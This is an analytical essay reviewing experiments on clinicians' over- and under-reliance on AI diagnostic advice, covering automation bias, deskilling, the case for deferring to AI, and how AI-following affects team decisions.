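Gaube and colleagues sent eight chest X-rays, each with a short case history and a suggested diagnosis, to 138 radiologists and 127 doctors trained in internal or emergency medicine. Human experts had written all the advice, but some participants read that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. Each participant received six accurate suggestions and two inaccurate ones.

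Radiologists performed 40% better with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice, and the other doctors 38% better. Labelling the advice as AI-generated made no significant difference to accuracy in either group. Radiologists rated the same suggestions as lower in quality when they believed a machine had produced them, but followed them just as much. Their opinion of the AI was therefore a poor guide to whether they would resist its advice.

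Individuals differed a great deal. Among the internal and emergency medicine doctors, 42% got both cases with wrong advice wrong, and 17% got both right. Among the radiologists, 28% got both wrong and 28% got both right. Each person saw only two such cases, so some of this variation must be luck.

The experiment had no group without advice, so it can't show how many of these mistakes the doctors would have made alone. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) included a baseline without advice. According to McKnight's Senior Living, 457 clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused a patient's acute respiratory failure. They assessed two cases with no AI, then three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a model the researchers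 had systematically biased.

Patient Safety Learning's summary of the trial reports that standard predictions with explanations raised accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over the baseline without AI, while biased predictions lowered it by 11.3. Explanations didn't reverse this loss, although they should have revealed the bias. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* notes that they explicitly highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

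### Physicians trained to doubt the machine

The tools in those experiments gave a short diagnosis or a probability, whereas a language model gives reasons for its answer in fluent prose. A reader might mistake that fluency for reliability. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes this concern as plausible but not directly tested in the studies it identified.

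Qazi and colleagues came fairly close to testing this in a randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Between June and August 2025, each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Both groups could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as ordinary reference sources. For the 22 physicians in the treatment group, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Because the researchers planted these errors, it matters little that OpenAI now has much better models.

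Three physicians who did not know the group assignments scored the answers on the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence cited for and against each, and the next steps in the investigation. The group with error-free recommendations averaged 84.9%, and the group with flawed recommendations averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). On the leading diagnosis alone, the groups scored 90.5% and 76.1%, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points.

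These averages probably understate the effect of a bad recommendation, because half of the treatment group's recommendations were sound. If the two groups scored equally on the three cases with sound recommendations, the treatment group scored about 28 points lower on the other three. Some participants also didn't look at the advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT.

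But some of the gap may reflect the help the control group got from correct recommendations, rather than harm from wrong ones. The treatment group lost that help in three cases, so it would have scored lower even if it had ignored every error. As a rough guide, good and bad AI were 15.7 points apart in Jabbour's study, and 4.4 of those points were the benefit of the good AI. Qazi and colleagues cannot separate the two effects because they had no group working without AI.

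### Bias, or just bad information?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu raise a more basic objection to the trial, which is that wrong information makes people do worse wherever it comes from. A doctor who reads a confident but mistaken referral letter will also tend to start in the wrong place, but this isn't called automation bias. The trial compared wrong advice from a machine with right advice from the same machine, so on this view its result may be the ordinary effect of misinformation rather than of special deference to AI.

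To separate the two explanations, an experiment would have to give two groups of physicians identical wrong advice, telling one group that it came from a language model and the other that it came from a senior colleague. A third group would receive no advice, as a baseline for measuring how much harm the advice did. If more physicians abandoned a correct diagnosis when the advice was attributed to the language model, there would be a bias specific to machines. If the two attributions had the same effect, Zwaan and colleagues would be right.

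Gaube and colleagues' experiment, published years before the objection, included the first two groups, and its result supports the objection. The same wrong advice did about as much harm when attributed to a radiologist as when attributed to an AI. This result is not conclusive, because the experiment used only eight X-rays and may have missed a modest difference. The advice was also written by radiologists, so it may lack whatever is distinctive about a language model's output.

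Gaube and colleagues point out that doctors normally ask a colleague after looking at the case themselves, whereas software can present its answer at the start. Their experiment couldn't show the effect of this difference, because the advice came with the X-ray whether it was labeled as coming from a person or from AI. If early advice stops doctors from making a proper search, software could do more harm than colleagues in practice, even though doctors give both the same credence. A better experiment would vary the timing as well as the label, and record which findings each physician looked at, since diagnostic scores don't measure the search.

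The dispute matters because a hospital's response to overtrust should depend on its cause. A warning that AI makes mistakes would help if doctors have a special faith in machines, but if they are simply poor at rejecting wrong advice, they need a habit of checking advice from colleagues as well as from AI.

### Halfway to the machine's answer

Rosbach and colleagues recorded experts' judgements before giving them any advice. They recruited 28 people who work with pathology samples (25 pathologists, two residents and one other member of staff), most with over 15 years' experience. Participants looked at patches of stained tissue and estimated what percentage of the cells were tumour cells. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too little tumour, which may lead to the wrong treatment. Pathologists usually estimate it by eye and often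 disagree.

Each participant assessed 20 patches alone and, at least two weeks later, the same 20 with an AI's estimate on the screen. The researchers used real estimates from a working AI system, which were highly accurate on about half the patches and substantially wrong on the rest.

In the analysis of automation bias, an estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the threshold for direct DNA sequencing. In 67 of the 560 assessments made with AI, participants switched to the AI's side of the threshold. They corrected a wrong judgement in 29 of these cases and abandoned a correct one in the other 38. Those 38 cases give the 7% automation bias rate in the paper's abstract, which is close to the 6% to 11% that an earlier review found in other medical specialties.

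The advice did more harm than good among the 67 changes, but the experts' estimates improved overall. With unlimited time, their average distance from the true percentage fell from 13.6 to 11.7 points. Both results can hold because estimates can move closer to the truth on most patches and still cross to the wrong side of the cutoff on a few.

Anchoring accounts for many of those crossings. The average weight of advice was 0.51, meaning that experts moved about halfway from their own estimate to the AI's. Suppose an expert's own estimate is 20%, the truth is 18% and the AI's estimate is 40%. Moving only halfway to the AI's estimate gives 30%, which is enough to reverse the decision, so the expert wrongly concludes that the sample contains enough tumour.

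A statistical model of the final estimates gave similar weights to the expert's first estimate (0.55) and the AI's (0.44). Similar weights don't necessarily show a bias. Rosbach and colleagues cite research suggesting that moving halfway towards advice is generally rational if the advice is independent and well-intentioned, and that people usually move only about 30% of the way. But the experts still moved towards the AI's estimate when it was further from the truth than their own, though they moved less, and this is better evidence of a bias.

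The gap of two weeks or more stops people from simply remembering their first answers, but it also allows their estimates to change for reasons other than the AI's advice. Experts who repeat a hard visual estimate don't always give the same figure, and some would have crossed the 25% line without AI. A group that made both estimates unaided would have shown how many. Until someone tests this, 7% is best treated as an upper estimate for this task.

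### When the evidence seems to back the machine

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked for both answers in one sitting, which avoids that problem. Their system, CORA, searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports, then answers questions with citations. In the study, 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries answered 16 questions each. For each question, they first answered alone, then read CORA's answer and sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and answered again.

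Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. On the stricter measure, which covers just the 48 decisions where the physician was right and CORA was wrong, the physicians held firm in only 31, or 65%.

In almost all the cases where physicians gave up a correct answer, they thought a citation supported the wrong one. Physicians who saw no support in the sources kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases. Those who thought at least one source supported CORA kept theirs in only 8 of 23, so looking up the source did not protect the other 15. The instructions, repeated above every rating, were to judge the sources separately from the answer. But a physician who was already coming round to CORA's view may have read the source more generously, just as the emergency doctor read the haze on the X-ray. The citations were not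 assigned at random, so the figures can't show whether they changed physicians' minds or seemed supportive because physicians already agreed with CORA.

### How often this happens

The 7% in the pathology experiment and the 35% of correct answers that Chanda's physicians gave up differ mostly because they have different denominators. Rosbach and colleagues divide by all assessments, including the many in which the AI was right or the expert was wrong from the start. Counted that way, Chanda's physicians gave up a correct answer for CORA's wrong one in 17 of 736 decisions, or about 2%.

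The rate also depends heavily on how often the AI is wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) includes a randomised crossover trial of an AI model that helps pathologists diagnose lung tissue. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings. In 12 of those 120, pathologists replaced a correct diagnosis with the model's wrong one, which is 0.2% of all readings. They replaced a wrong diagnosis with a correct one in 477 readings.

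Experiments on wrong advice contain far more of it than clinicians would see on an average day. A quarter of the suggestions were wrong in Gaube's experiment, and half of the AI predictions in Jabbour's came from the biased model. Researchers need that many errors to measure their effect, but the resulting drops in accuracy only describe what happens when an AI fails. An AI that is rarely wrong can still do harm, because a pathologist who has seen a thousand good answers may be less ready for the next bad one than a volunteer who has just seen two bad ones in a row.

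Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies from 2015 to 2025, and 121 (86%) reported positive findings on their chosen outcomes. Strong and colleagues warn against reading this as an estimate of effectiveness, since the outcomes varied widely and few studies followed patients. Only 57 of the studies measured trust, and 41 of those relied mainly on self-reports. The evidence that clinicians over-rely on AI is therefore much stronger than the evidence that overtrust is the reason.

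In one of the larger experiments, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025, *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*) had 223 dermatologists classify skin lesions as benign or malignant before and after AI advice. Those more inclined to trust technology in general reported more trust in the system, and those who trusted it more relied on it more, though the effect was small. When the AI was wrong, the dermatologists kept their correct judgement in 487 of 569 cases (86%), but they also rejected most of the good advice.

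### Who is more susceptible

Novices accept wrong advice more often than experienced clinicians in nearly every comparison. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table gives the share of mammograms that readers rated correctly.

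| Readers | AI suggestion right | AI suggestion wrong | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

When the suggestions were correct, the three groups performed almost equally well. A department that checked its readers' results while the software was working well could not have told which readers depended on it. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced readers did best, but they still got more than half of the cases wrong.

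Students show the same weakness in other fields. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of people reading X-rays, incorrect AI feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 points across all participants and by 9.6 among students. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* tested primary care doctors and medical students on ear infections, using an index on which values above 1 mean the AI is misleading people. Students scored 1.4, doctors with up to five years' experience 1.2, and those with at least eleven years 0.9.

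Nurses have received less attention than doctors. Dane Morey of Ohio State University led a study in *npj Digital Medicine* in which 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses assessed ten past patient cases with an AI's help. Tognetti (2025), in *Human Performance Collapses When AI Is Wrong*, reports that their decisions followed the algorithm's, whether it was right or wrong. The sample is large for this field, but nearly all of the participants were students, and twelve licensed nurses are too few to show whether years on a ward make nurses less likely to follow wrong advice.

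Experience does not always help clinicians resist wrong advice, and it is unclear which kind does. Gaube's radiologists resisted it better than the emergency and internal medicine doctors, but within each group neither years of practice nor any other characteristic the researchers measured predicted who would be misled. Skill at the particular task may matter more than seniority. Consistent with this, *What's the Difference?* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted self-diagnosis, cites a study by Kücking and colleagues in which non-specialists were especially likely to accept incorrect recommendations.

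Experienced clinicians might resist bad advice only because they give less weight to all advice. In the pathology experiment, the weight participants gave the AI's estimate fell by 0.06 with each step up through four bands of experience, whether the estimate was good or bad. Küper and colleagues also found that experience lowered reliance on AI. In the ear infection study, however, more experienced doctors were both less easily misled and less likely to stick with their own mistakes, which suggests they were better at telling good advice from bad. A hospital that puts its senior staff in charge of catching the AI's errors is assuming they have this ability, but the studies disagree on whether experience brings it.

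Pathologists who were more confident in their unaided estimates gave the AI slightly less weight, but those who felt more confident while using the AI gave it more. The second result could mean that confidence makes people careless, or that adopting a second opinion makes them more confident. Doctors in Gaube's study were less confident in wrong diagnoses than in correct ones, which suggests that they kept some doubt after receiving bad advice, though they still committed to the wrong diagnoses.

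### Time pressure

Rosbach and colleagues tested whether time pressure makes experts accept more wrong AI advice by giving them a ten-second countdown on half of the patches. Experts abandoned a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one in 19 of 280 cases both with and without the countdown. They did rely on the AI more when hurried, as the average weight they gave its advice rose from 0.48 to 0.54, a statistically significant difference.

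The paper also reports that errors were larger under time pressure. The final estimate was 27.8 points from the truth on average in the 19 hurried cases, compared with 19.4 in the other 19. This finding is weaker than the increase in reliance because errors varied so widely within each group, with standard deviations of around 20 points, that chance could easily produce a gap of this size.

An earlier experiment from the same group, *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), examined cases that reliance ratios leave out, in which the AI agrees with a pathologist who is already wrong. According to *What's the Difference?*, the AI's agreement reinforced the mistaken estimate, which the researchers call false confirmation. Time pressure weakened this effect, possibly because hurried pathologists had too little time to be reassured by the agreement. Earlier work outside medicine is also inconsistent.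 Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which people relied on automation more under time pressure and another in which they relied on it less.

A countdown may be a poor imitation of the time pressure on a busy day. Pathologists are usually short of time because many samples are waiting, and they can decide which ones deserve a second look. A limit of ten seconds per patch removes that choice. A better test would give them sixty slides to finish before lunch, with a handful of wrong AI estimates among them.

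## Undertrust: rejecting good advice

Goh, Gallo and colleagues reported in 2024 that a language model diagnosed written cases better on its own than physicians did when they could consult it. In their trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 50 physicians worked through up to six cases each. Half could consult OpenAI's GPT-4 as well as their usual references, and half had only the references. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it.

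Some of the physicians probably received better answers than their own and rejected them, but others may never have seen those answers. The researchers wrote the prompt for the model's solo attempt and gave it the whole case, while the physicians typed whatever they liked. A doctor who asked only about the side effects of one drug would not have seen the model's diagnosis, so she could not have rejected it.

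### Why a doctor dismisses a correct answer

Suppose a 34-year-old woman comes to an emergency department breathless and frightened. The doctor thinks she is having a panic attack. An AI tool correctly identifies a possible blood clot in her lung, but the doctor sends her home.

She may be thinking of last month, when the same tool flagged a clot in a patient who clearly had asthma. In *Algorithm aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested the effect of seeing such errors. Participants forecast outcomes such as how well business students would do, then chose whether their pay would depend on a human's forecasts or a statistical model's. Those who had seen the model's forecasts, including its mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it outperform the human. People also lost confidence in the model faster than in a human who made the same mistake. About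 75% of studies on the topic find some such aversion, according to an essay summarised in Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026).

A long run of false alarms does similar damage more slowly, and it distorts what the doctor learns about the tool. If she acts on a false alarm and orders a scan, it comes back clear and she remembers the wasted hour. But she may never find out that she ignored a true alarm, because the patient may collapse two days later near a different hospital. She therefore learns of nearly all the false alarms she acted on but few of the warnings she was wrong to dismiss, so even with a perfect memory she can end up trusting the tool less than its record deserves. The best-known example of this problem is overridden drug alerts.

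A clinician may also reject good advice because she is confident in her own judgement. In *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making*, Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues (2022) asked 21 endoscopists to judge whether growths in 504 colonoscopy videos were adenomas, a type that can turn into cancer. The endoscopists judged every video alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's opinion on the screen. When the AI disagreed with their first judgement, they switched to its answer 60% of the time if they had been very confident and 74% of the time if their confidence had been low. They had some grounds for this, since working alone they were right in 85% of their very confident judgements and 69% of their low-confidence ones. But the AI was also right 85% of the time when it gave a definite answer, so even a very confident endoscopist had no clear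 advantage over it.

Giving way to software may also feel like a loss of professional standing, particularly in front of a patient or a junior colleague. Algorithm aversion is reportedly strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians. This could be because they have more standing to lose, but experts also have better reasons to trust their own judgement. Reverberi's endoscopists don't fit the first explanation well, because both experts and beginners had slightly more confidence in the AI than in themselves, and it influenced the experts almost as much as the beginners. However, they were watching videos on an online platform, so deferring to the AI posed little risk to their standing.

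The words "possible blood clot" give the doctor no reasons to weigh against her own. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* (Qian, 2026) describes interviews in which clinical professionals called explanations essential to their trust, especially when they disagreed with the AI. Yet the colonoscopy AI gave no reasons, only a label that could change from one video frame to the next. The endoscopists took a steady label to mean the AI was confident and frequent gaps to mean it was unsure. When they disagreed with the AI, they followed it 89% of the time if it seemed very confident and 28% if it seemed very unsure. Their impressions of its confidence were a good guide to its accuracy, so a clear signal of reliability in each case may give clinicians some of what they expect from explanations.

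The doctor may also have consulted the tool only to confirm what she already believed. She would have accepted "panic attack" as support, but she treats "blood clot" as a malfunction, and advice used this way can't correct a mistake. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers in the 2024 trial, told the *New York Times* that the physicians had not listened when the model disagreed with them.

### How much accuracy goes unused

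Rodman and colleagues then tested management reasoning, which means choosing tests and treatments while weighing risks, costs and the patient's wishes. In their randomised trial, described in Mitchell's *Better Together* (2025), 92 physicians worked through five cases based on real patients. Those with a chatbot scored significantly higher than those with conventional resources, and about as high as the chatbot alone. The share of responses that could have caused mild to moderate harm was 3.7% with the chatbot and 5.3% without it. Ratings for severe harm were nearly identical.

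So the physicians in this trial did not obviously lose accuracy by underusing the chatbot. One possible reason is that a model has less of an advantage in management, where there may be no single right answer, than in diagnosis. But the chatbot users also spent nearly two minutes longer on each case, and Rodman suggests the chatbot may merely have encouraged them to slow down and reflect. A comparison group required to spend two extra minutes per case without AI would help test that explanation.

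Results differ even within dermatology. In Chanda's study, physicians could read the AI's sources and used its answers to correct 110 mistakes, whereas the dermatologists in Küper's study rejected most of the good advice they received.

The colonoscopy experiment had one of the more encouraging results. Endoscopists' accuracy rose from 76.8% to 80.2% with the AI, and Reverberi and colleagues conclude that the team outperformed both the endoscopists and the AI alone. Whether it outperformed the AI depends on how one counts the lesions on which the AI gave no clear answer. The AI scored 72.9% if these count as errors, but 84.9% on the lesions where the endoscopists saw a definite answer.

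A rough calculation from these figures suggests that the endoscopists could have gained more from the AI. If they had adopted all its definite answers and used their own judgement for the remaining assessments (about 14%), they would have needed to get only 52% of those right to match the 80.2% they achieved. That is a low target, although they might still have missed it because those lesions were probably difficult.

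### Microsoft's system and its simulated patients

The AI advice available to clinicians has become more accurate since 2024. In October 2026, Microsoft researchers published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that works towards a diagnosis step by step. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On more typical emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

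*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, describes the method. Each hard case begins with two or three sentences about the patient. The physician or AI then asks questions, orders tests and decides when to commit to a diagnosis. A separate language model has the case file and reveals only the requested findings.

MAI-DxO has one language model play a panel of five doctors. One ranks the most likely diagnoses, another chooses tests, a third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, a fourth watches the cost, and a fifth checks for consistency. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had swallowed hand sanitiser. Without the panel, OpenAI's o3 model settled on antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and got the diagnosis wrong after $3,431 of tests and other costs. With the panel, the same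 model asked about hand sanitiser at the start, the patient admitted drinking it, and the model reached the correct diagnosis for $795.

The experiment is a fair test of how well a lone generalist and an AI investigate the same written case, but a ward differs in ways that matter for trust. A generalist with a baffling patient would normally call a specialist, and the study did not include specialist teams. The simulated results also arrive immediately and in tidy clinical language. If someone orders a test that the original patient never had, the model with access to the case file makes up a plausible result. On a ward, the patient may be too confused to answer questions, and the scanner may be booked for days.

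None of the patients in the hard cases was healthy, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often their system finds a disease that isn't there. That rate could decide whether staff keep following the system's advice, however well it does on the hardest cases. If a tool screened 1,000 emergency patients, 20 of whom had a dangerous illness, and it caught all 20 but wrongly flagged 5% of the others, it would raise 49 false alarms along with the 20 true ones.

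The physicians in the comparison worked without MAI-DxO's advice, so their scores indicate how much they might gain from it but not whether they would take it. Microsoft plans a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, and The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) reports that it will cover triage in emergency waiting rooms. Real patients will talk to the system, and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent ones. This will test accuracy under better conditions, but measuring reliance will still require a trial in which physicians see the advice.

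### Do the two together beat the better one?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro et al., 2024) provides the largest body of evidence on this, pooling 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. On average, humans with AI did better than humans alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. When humans outperformed the AI, the combination did better than the humans alone, but when the AI outperformed the humans, the combination did significantly worse than the AI alone.

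The second result is evidence of unused accuracy in many settings, though most of the experiments may have had nothing to do with medicine.

Liu and colleagues pooled 52 healthcare studies and found that AI generally improved clinicians' performance. On average, however, clinicians working with AI did not outperform the AI alone or whichever of the two performed better alone. Qian adds that teams sometimes beat both, but less often than expected, and that results depended on how clinicians and AI divided the work.

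The two meta-analyses sound alike but could lead a hospital to different decisions. If adding a doctor to a good AI lowers accuracy, keeping the doctor in charge means some patients miss out on a correct diagnosis. If accuracy stays the same, the hospital can keep a doctor for other reasons, such as having somebody accountable. Liu's finding that teams fail to outperform the AI does not establish that they do worse.

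Gonzalez and colleagues cite clinical research in which human-AI teams outperformed both humans and AI working alone when the clinicians were trained to question the AI's output and the system gave evidence for its recommendations. Most hospitals do not yet provide either, so the average performance of human-AI teams may reflect poor preparation rather than a fixed limit.

### The argument for deference

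If the AI is better than the team, why should a doctor overrule it at all? Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist and former White House health adviser, and three co-authors pressed this point in the medical journal *JAMA* in August 2026. Khosla Ventures' *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* reproduces the opening of their essay. The four expect AI alone to provide better care than physicians, with or without AI, in five cognitive tasks: gathering information, diagnosing, choosing tests, prescribing according to guidelines and managing chronic disease. Two of them, Vinod Khosla and Neal Khosla, have a stake in the outcome. Vinod has invested in OpenAI and Curai Health, which Neal runs.

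Reduced to its steps, the argument for deference runs as follows:

1. On a given task, the AI is right more often than the clinician.
2. The clinician cannot tell which of the AI's answers are wrong.
3. Overriding the AI therefore lowers accuracy.

The conclusion follows from the premises, at least when there are two possible answers. An AI that is more accurate overall than the clinician must be right in more than half of their disagreements. If she can't tell which ones, she loses more correct answers than she gains by overriding the AI. In the example of the hundred nodules, overriding it at random in half of the 30 disagreements would lose about ten correct answers and gain about five.

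Critics therefore have to show that one of the premises is false on the ward, or that accuracy is the wrong thing to maximise.

### Is the AI really more accurate?

There is a good deal of evidence that AI advice is good, especially compared with that of individual generalists. Medical Economics lists several of the studies that Emanuel and his co-authors use. In one, OpenAI's o3 put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internal medicine physicians did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302. Brodeur and colleagues tested a model on 76 emergency department cases. Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that the model found the correct or nearly correct diagnosis at triage in 67.1% of them, compared with 50.0% to 55.3% for the physicians.

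The advantage shrinks against specialists who pool their opinions. *Conversational Large Language Models for Vestibular Diagnosis in Outpatient Clinics* compared ten models with a panel of five specialists on 227 patients' histories of dizziness and balance problems. The best models were right in 69.6% of cases and the panel's majority vote in 63.9%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Models are also better at some parts of diagnosis than others. According to HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026), Rao and colleagues found that models were accurate on final diagnoses but weaker at listing the possibilities to consider. That list may matter more for a patient who has just arrived.

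Newer models have already replaced several of those tested, so defenders can reasonably argue that such results quickly become outdated. But that argument supports deferring to a newer model only on tasks where someone has tested it against the clinicians who would otherwise decide.

A more basic objection is that an accurate answer may not help the patient. *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, a reply to the essay, cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics in which an AI system improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but had no effect on treatment failure, the main clinical outcome. Another trial with real patients supports Emanuel and his co-authors. People with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. However, adjusting insulin is a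 narrow task with rapid feedback, so it is one of the easier tasks on which to defer to AI.

In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, objects to the whole comparison because he doubts that performing a diagnostic test amounts to practising medicine. But the essay makes its claim only about cognitive tasks and says clinicians will still deliver babies and operate. Those other duties don't give a doctor a reason to overrule a diagnosis that is more likely to be right than hers.

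### Can clinicians tell when it is wrong?

The endoscopists in Reverberi's study could tell good AI advice from bad to some extent. Correct advice raised their odds of a correct diagnosis by a factor of about 3.5, while incorrect advice cut them by a factor of about 1.9. It is therefore too strong to assume that clinicians can't tell at all, but the argument against overriding AI advice still holds unless most of a clinician's overrides are right.

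A clinician is most likely to be right in rejecting an AI's advice when she has information that the AI lacks. In the hypothetical pneumonia case, only one nurse had heard from the daughter that the patient's confusion was new. If the AI's output attributed the confusion to long-standing dementia, the nurse would have an excellent reason to reject it. She would only need to know that nobody had entered the daughter's remark, not how the model works.

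A defender would tell the nurse to enter the remark and ask again, which is good advice when she has time and can put what she noticed into words. It is harder to follow when what she noticed is the way a patient is breathing. Defenders can also point out that the model in Brodeur's study had its biggest advantage at triage, when information was scarcest. But that study compared text-based reasoning, so it is weak evidence about a nurse who has seen and heard things that are missing from the text.

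Doctors may also have good reason to discount AI advice when a patient differs from those in the AI's training data. Medical Economics notes that physicians matched or beat AI in a few recent studies, including some cases with atypical features. For example, a doctor who knows that a tool was trained mainly on adults can reasonably give less weight to its reading of a child's scan.

Unusual patients are hard for doctors too, which gives the defenders a strong answer. Physicians with references solved barely a third of the *New England Journal* cases. MAI-DxO also did about as well on the 56 newest cases in the study's 2025 version, most of which appeared after its model's training ended, so it was not just recalling published answers. A doctor who overrides the AI because a patient is unusual is assuming that she handles unusual patients better than the AI does. She might be right about a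 child's scan, but she needs a reason specific to the case.

### When the likelier answer is the wrong choice

Even if both premises hold, a clinician may be right to go against the AI when one mistake is much worse than the other. Suppose the AI advises sending a man with chest pain home, and his doctor believes there is a 90% chance that this is correct. She can order another blood test, which will be needless nine times in ten, but without it she will miss a heart attack one time in ten. The test is worth ordering if a missed heart attack is more than nine times as bad as a needless test, which it surely is. An observer who counted only accuracy would record under-reliance in nine of every ten such cases, although the doctor trusted the AI exactly as much as its accuracy warranted.

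The expert endoscopists accepted the AI's wrong "adenoma" labels more often than the beginners did, which made them look worse at spotting bad advice. Reverberi and colleagues suggest that the experts preferred removing a harmless growth to leaving a dangerous one, and call this clinically prudent.

Designers can build these harms into the recommendation where people agree on how serious they are. An AI that puts the risk of a heart attack at 10% would then recommend the blood test, and the doctor would have nothing to override. But patients differ in how much they fear a missed cancer, a long hospital stay or another needle, so somebody has to find out what each patient prefers. Whether a court would accept either reason for overriding the AI, or for not overriding it, is a separate question.

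### Who would notice a failure?

Clinicians who defer to AI for years may lose the skill they need to recognise a bad answer. There is some evidence of this deskilling among endoscopists. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced it. The share in which endoscopists found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so other changes over the same months may explain part of the fall.

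Both sides use deskilling as an argument. Emanuel and his co-authors expect it to widen the gap between AI and physicians, which would strengthen the case for deferring. Their critics can answer that this argument is partly self-fulfilling, because deferring makes doctors worse at catching errors. A hospital whose doctors had lost that skill would be in trouble if a software update made the AI worse or a cyberattack took it offline for a week.

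The history of chess supports the essay's defenders. Computers overtook the best human players and, by 2017, the best teams of humans and computers. Nobody now asks a grandmaster to check a computer's moves. But in chess both players can see the whole board, and the game soon produces a result that nobody disputes. In medicine, a patient sent home with the wrong diagnosis may never come back, so the hospital may record the case as a success.

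Defenders of deference could also propose that a second AI check the first. That would catch some errors, though two models with similar training may make the same mistakes. Even a hospital that believes in deference needs clinicians to judge some cases without the AI, so that it can find out whether the AI is still more accurate than they are. It could set aside a random sample of low-risk cases and show clinicians the AI's answer only after they have given their own. This would keep up their skills and provide the comparison.

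## From one clinician's trust to a team's decision

Giving every clinician in a team a useful AI can make the team's decisions worse. A team is strong partly because its members make different mistakes, and it loses some of that strength when they all follow the same AI and repeat its errors.

### Three clinicians and one AI

Suppose three clinicians each judge whether a patient has a certain disease. Each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, so one clinician's mistake doesn't make the others more likely to be wrong. The team adopts the majority's answer. All three are right in 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51.2% of cases, and exactly two are right in 3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 38.4%. The majority is therefore right in 89.6% of cases, nearly ten percentage points more often than any one clinician alone.

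The hospital then introduces an AI that is right 85% of the time, and all three clinicians defer to it. Each clinician's accuracy rises by five percentage points, but the team's falls from 89.6% to 85%, which means 46 more wrong decisions in every 1,000. The team does worse because all three clinicians now give the same answer, so they can't correct each other's mistakes. Testing the clinicians one at a time would not detect this decline.

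If the AI is right 95% of the time, a team that always defers to it will also be right 95% of the time, and a team that ignores it will make 54 more mistakes per 1,000 decisions. Complete deference helps only if the AI is more accurate than the team's vote, which is itself more accurate than the average member.

Teams have other options besides ignoring the AI and deferring to it:

| How the team decides | AI right 85% of the time | AI right 95% of the time |
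|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, ignoring the AI | 89.6% | 89.6% |
| One member copies the AI, then all three vote | 91.2% | 94.4% |
| Two or three members copy the AI, then all three vote | 85.0% | 95.0% |
| All three vote first; the AI adds a fourth vote and settles ties | 92.0% | 96.8% |

The team does better when one member copies the AI, because that member's vote then reflects a new and slightly better opinion. If a second member also copies it, the two always form a majority and the third clinician's judgement no longer counts. The last method, in which the team overrules the AI only when all three clinicians disagree with it, does best with either AI. So even the weaker AI is worth having if the clinicians commit to their own answers before they see the AI's.

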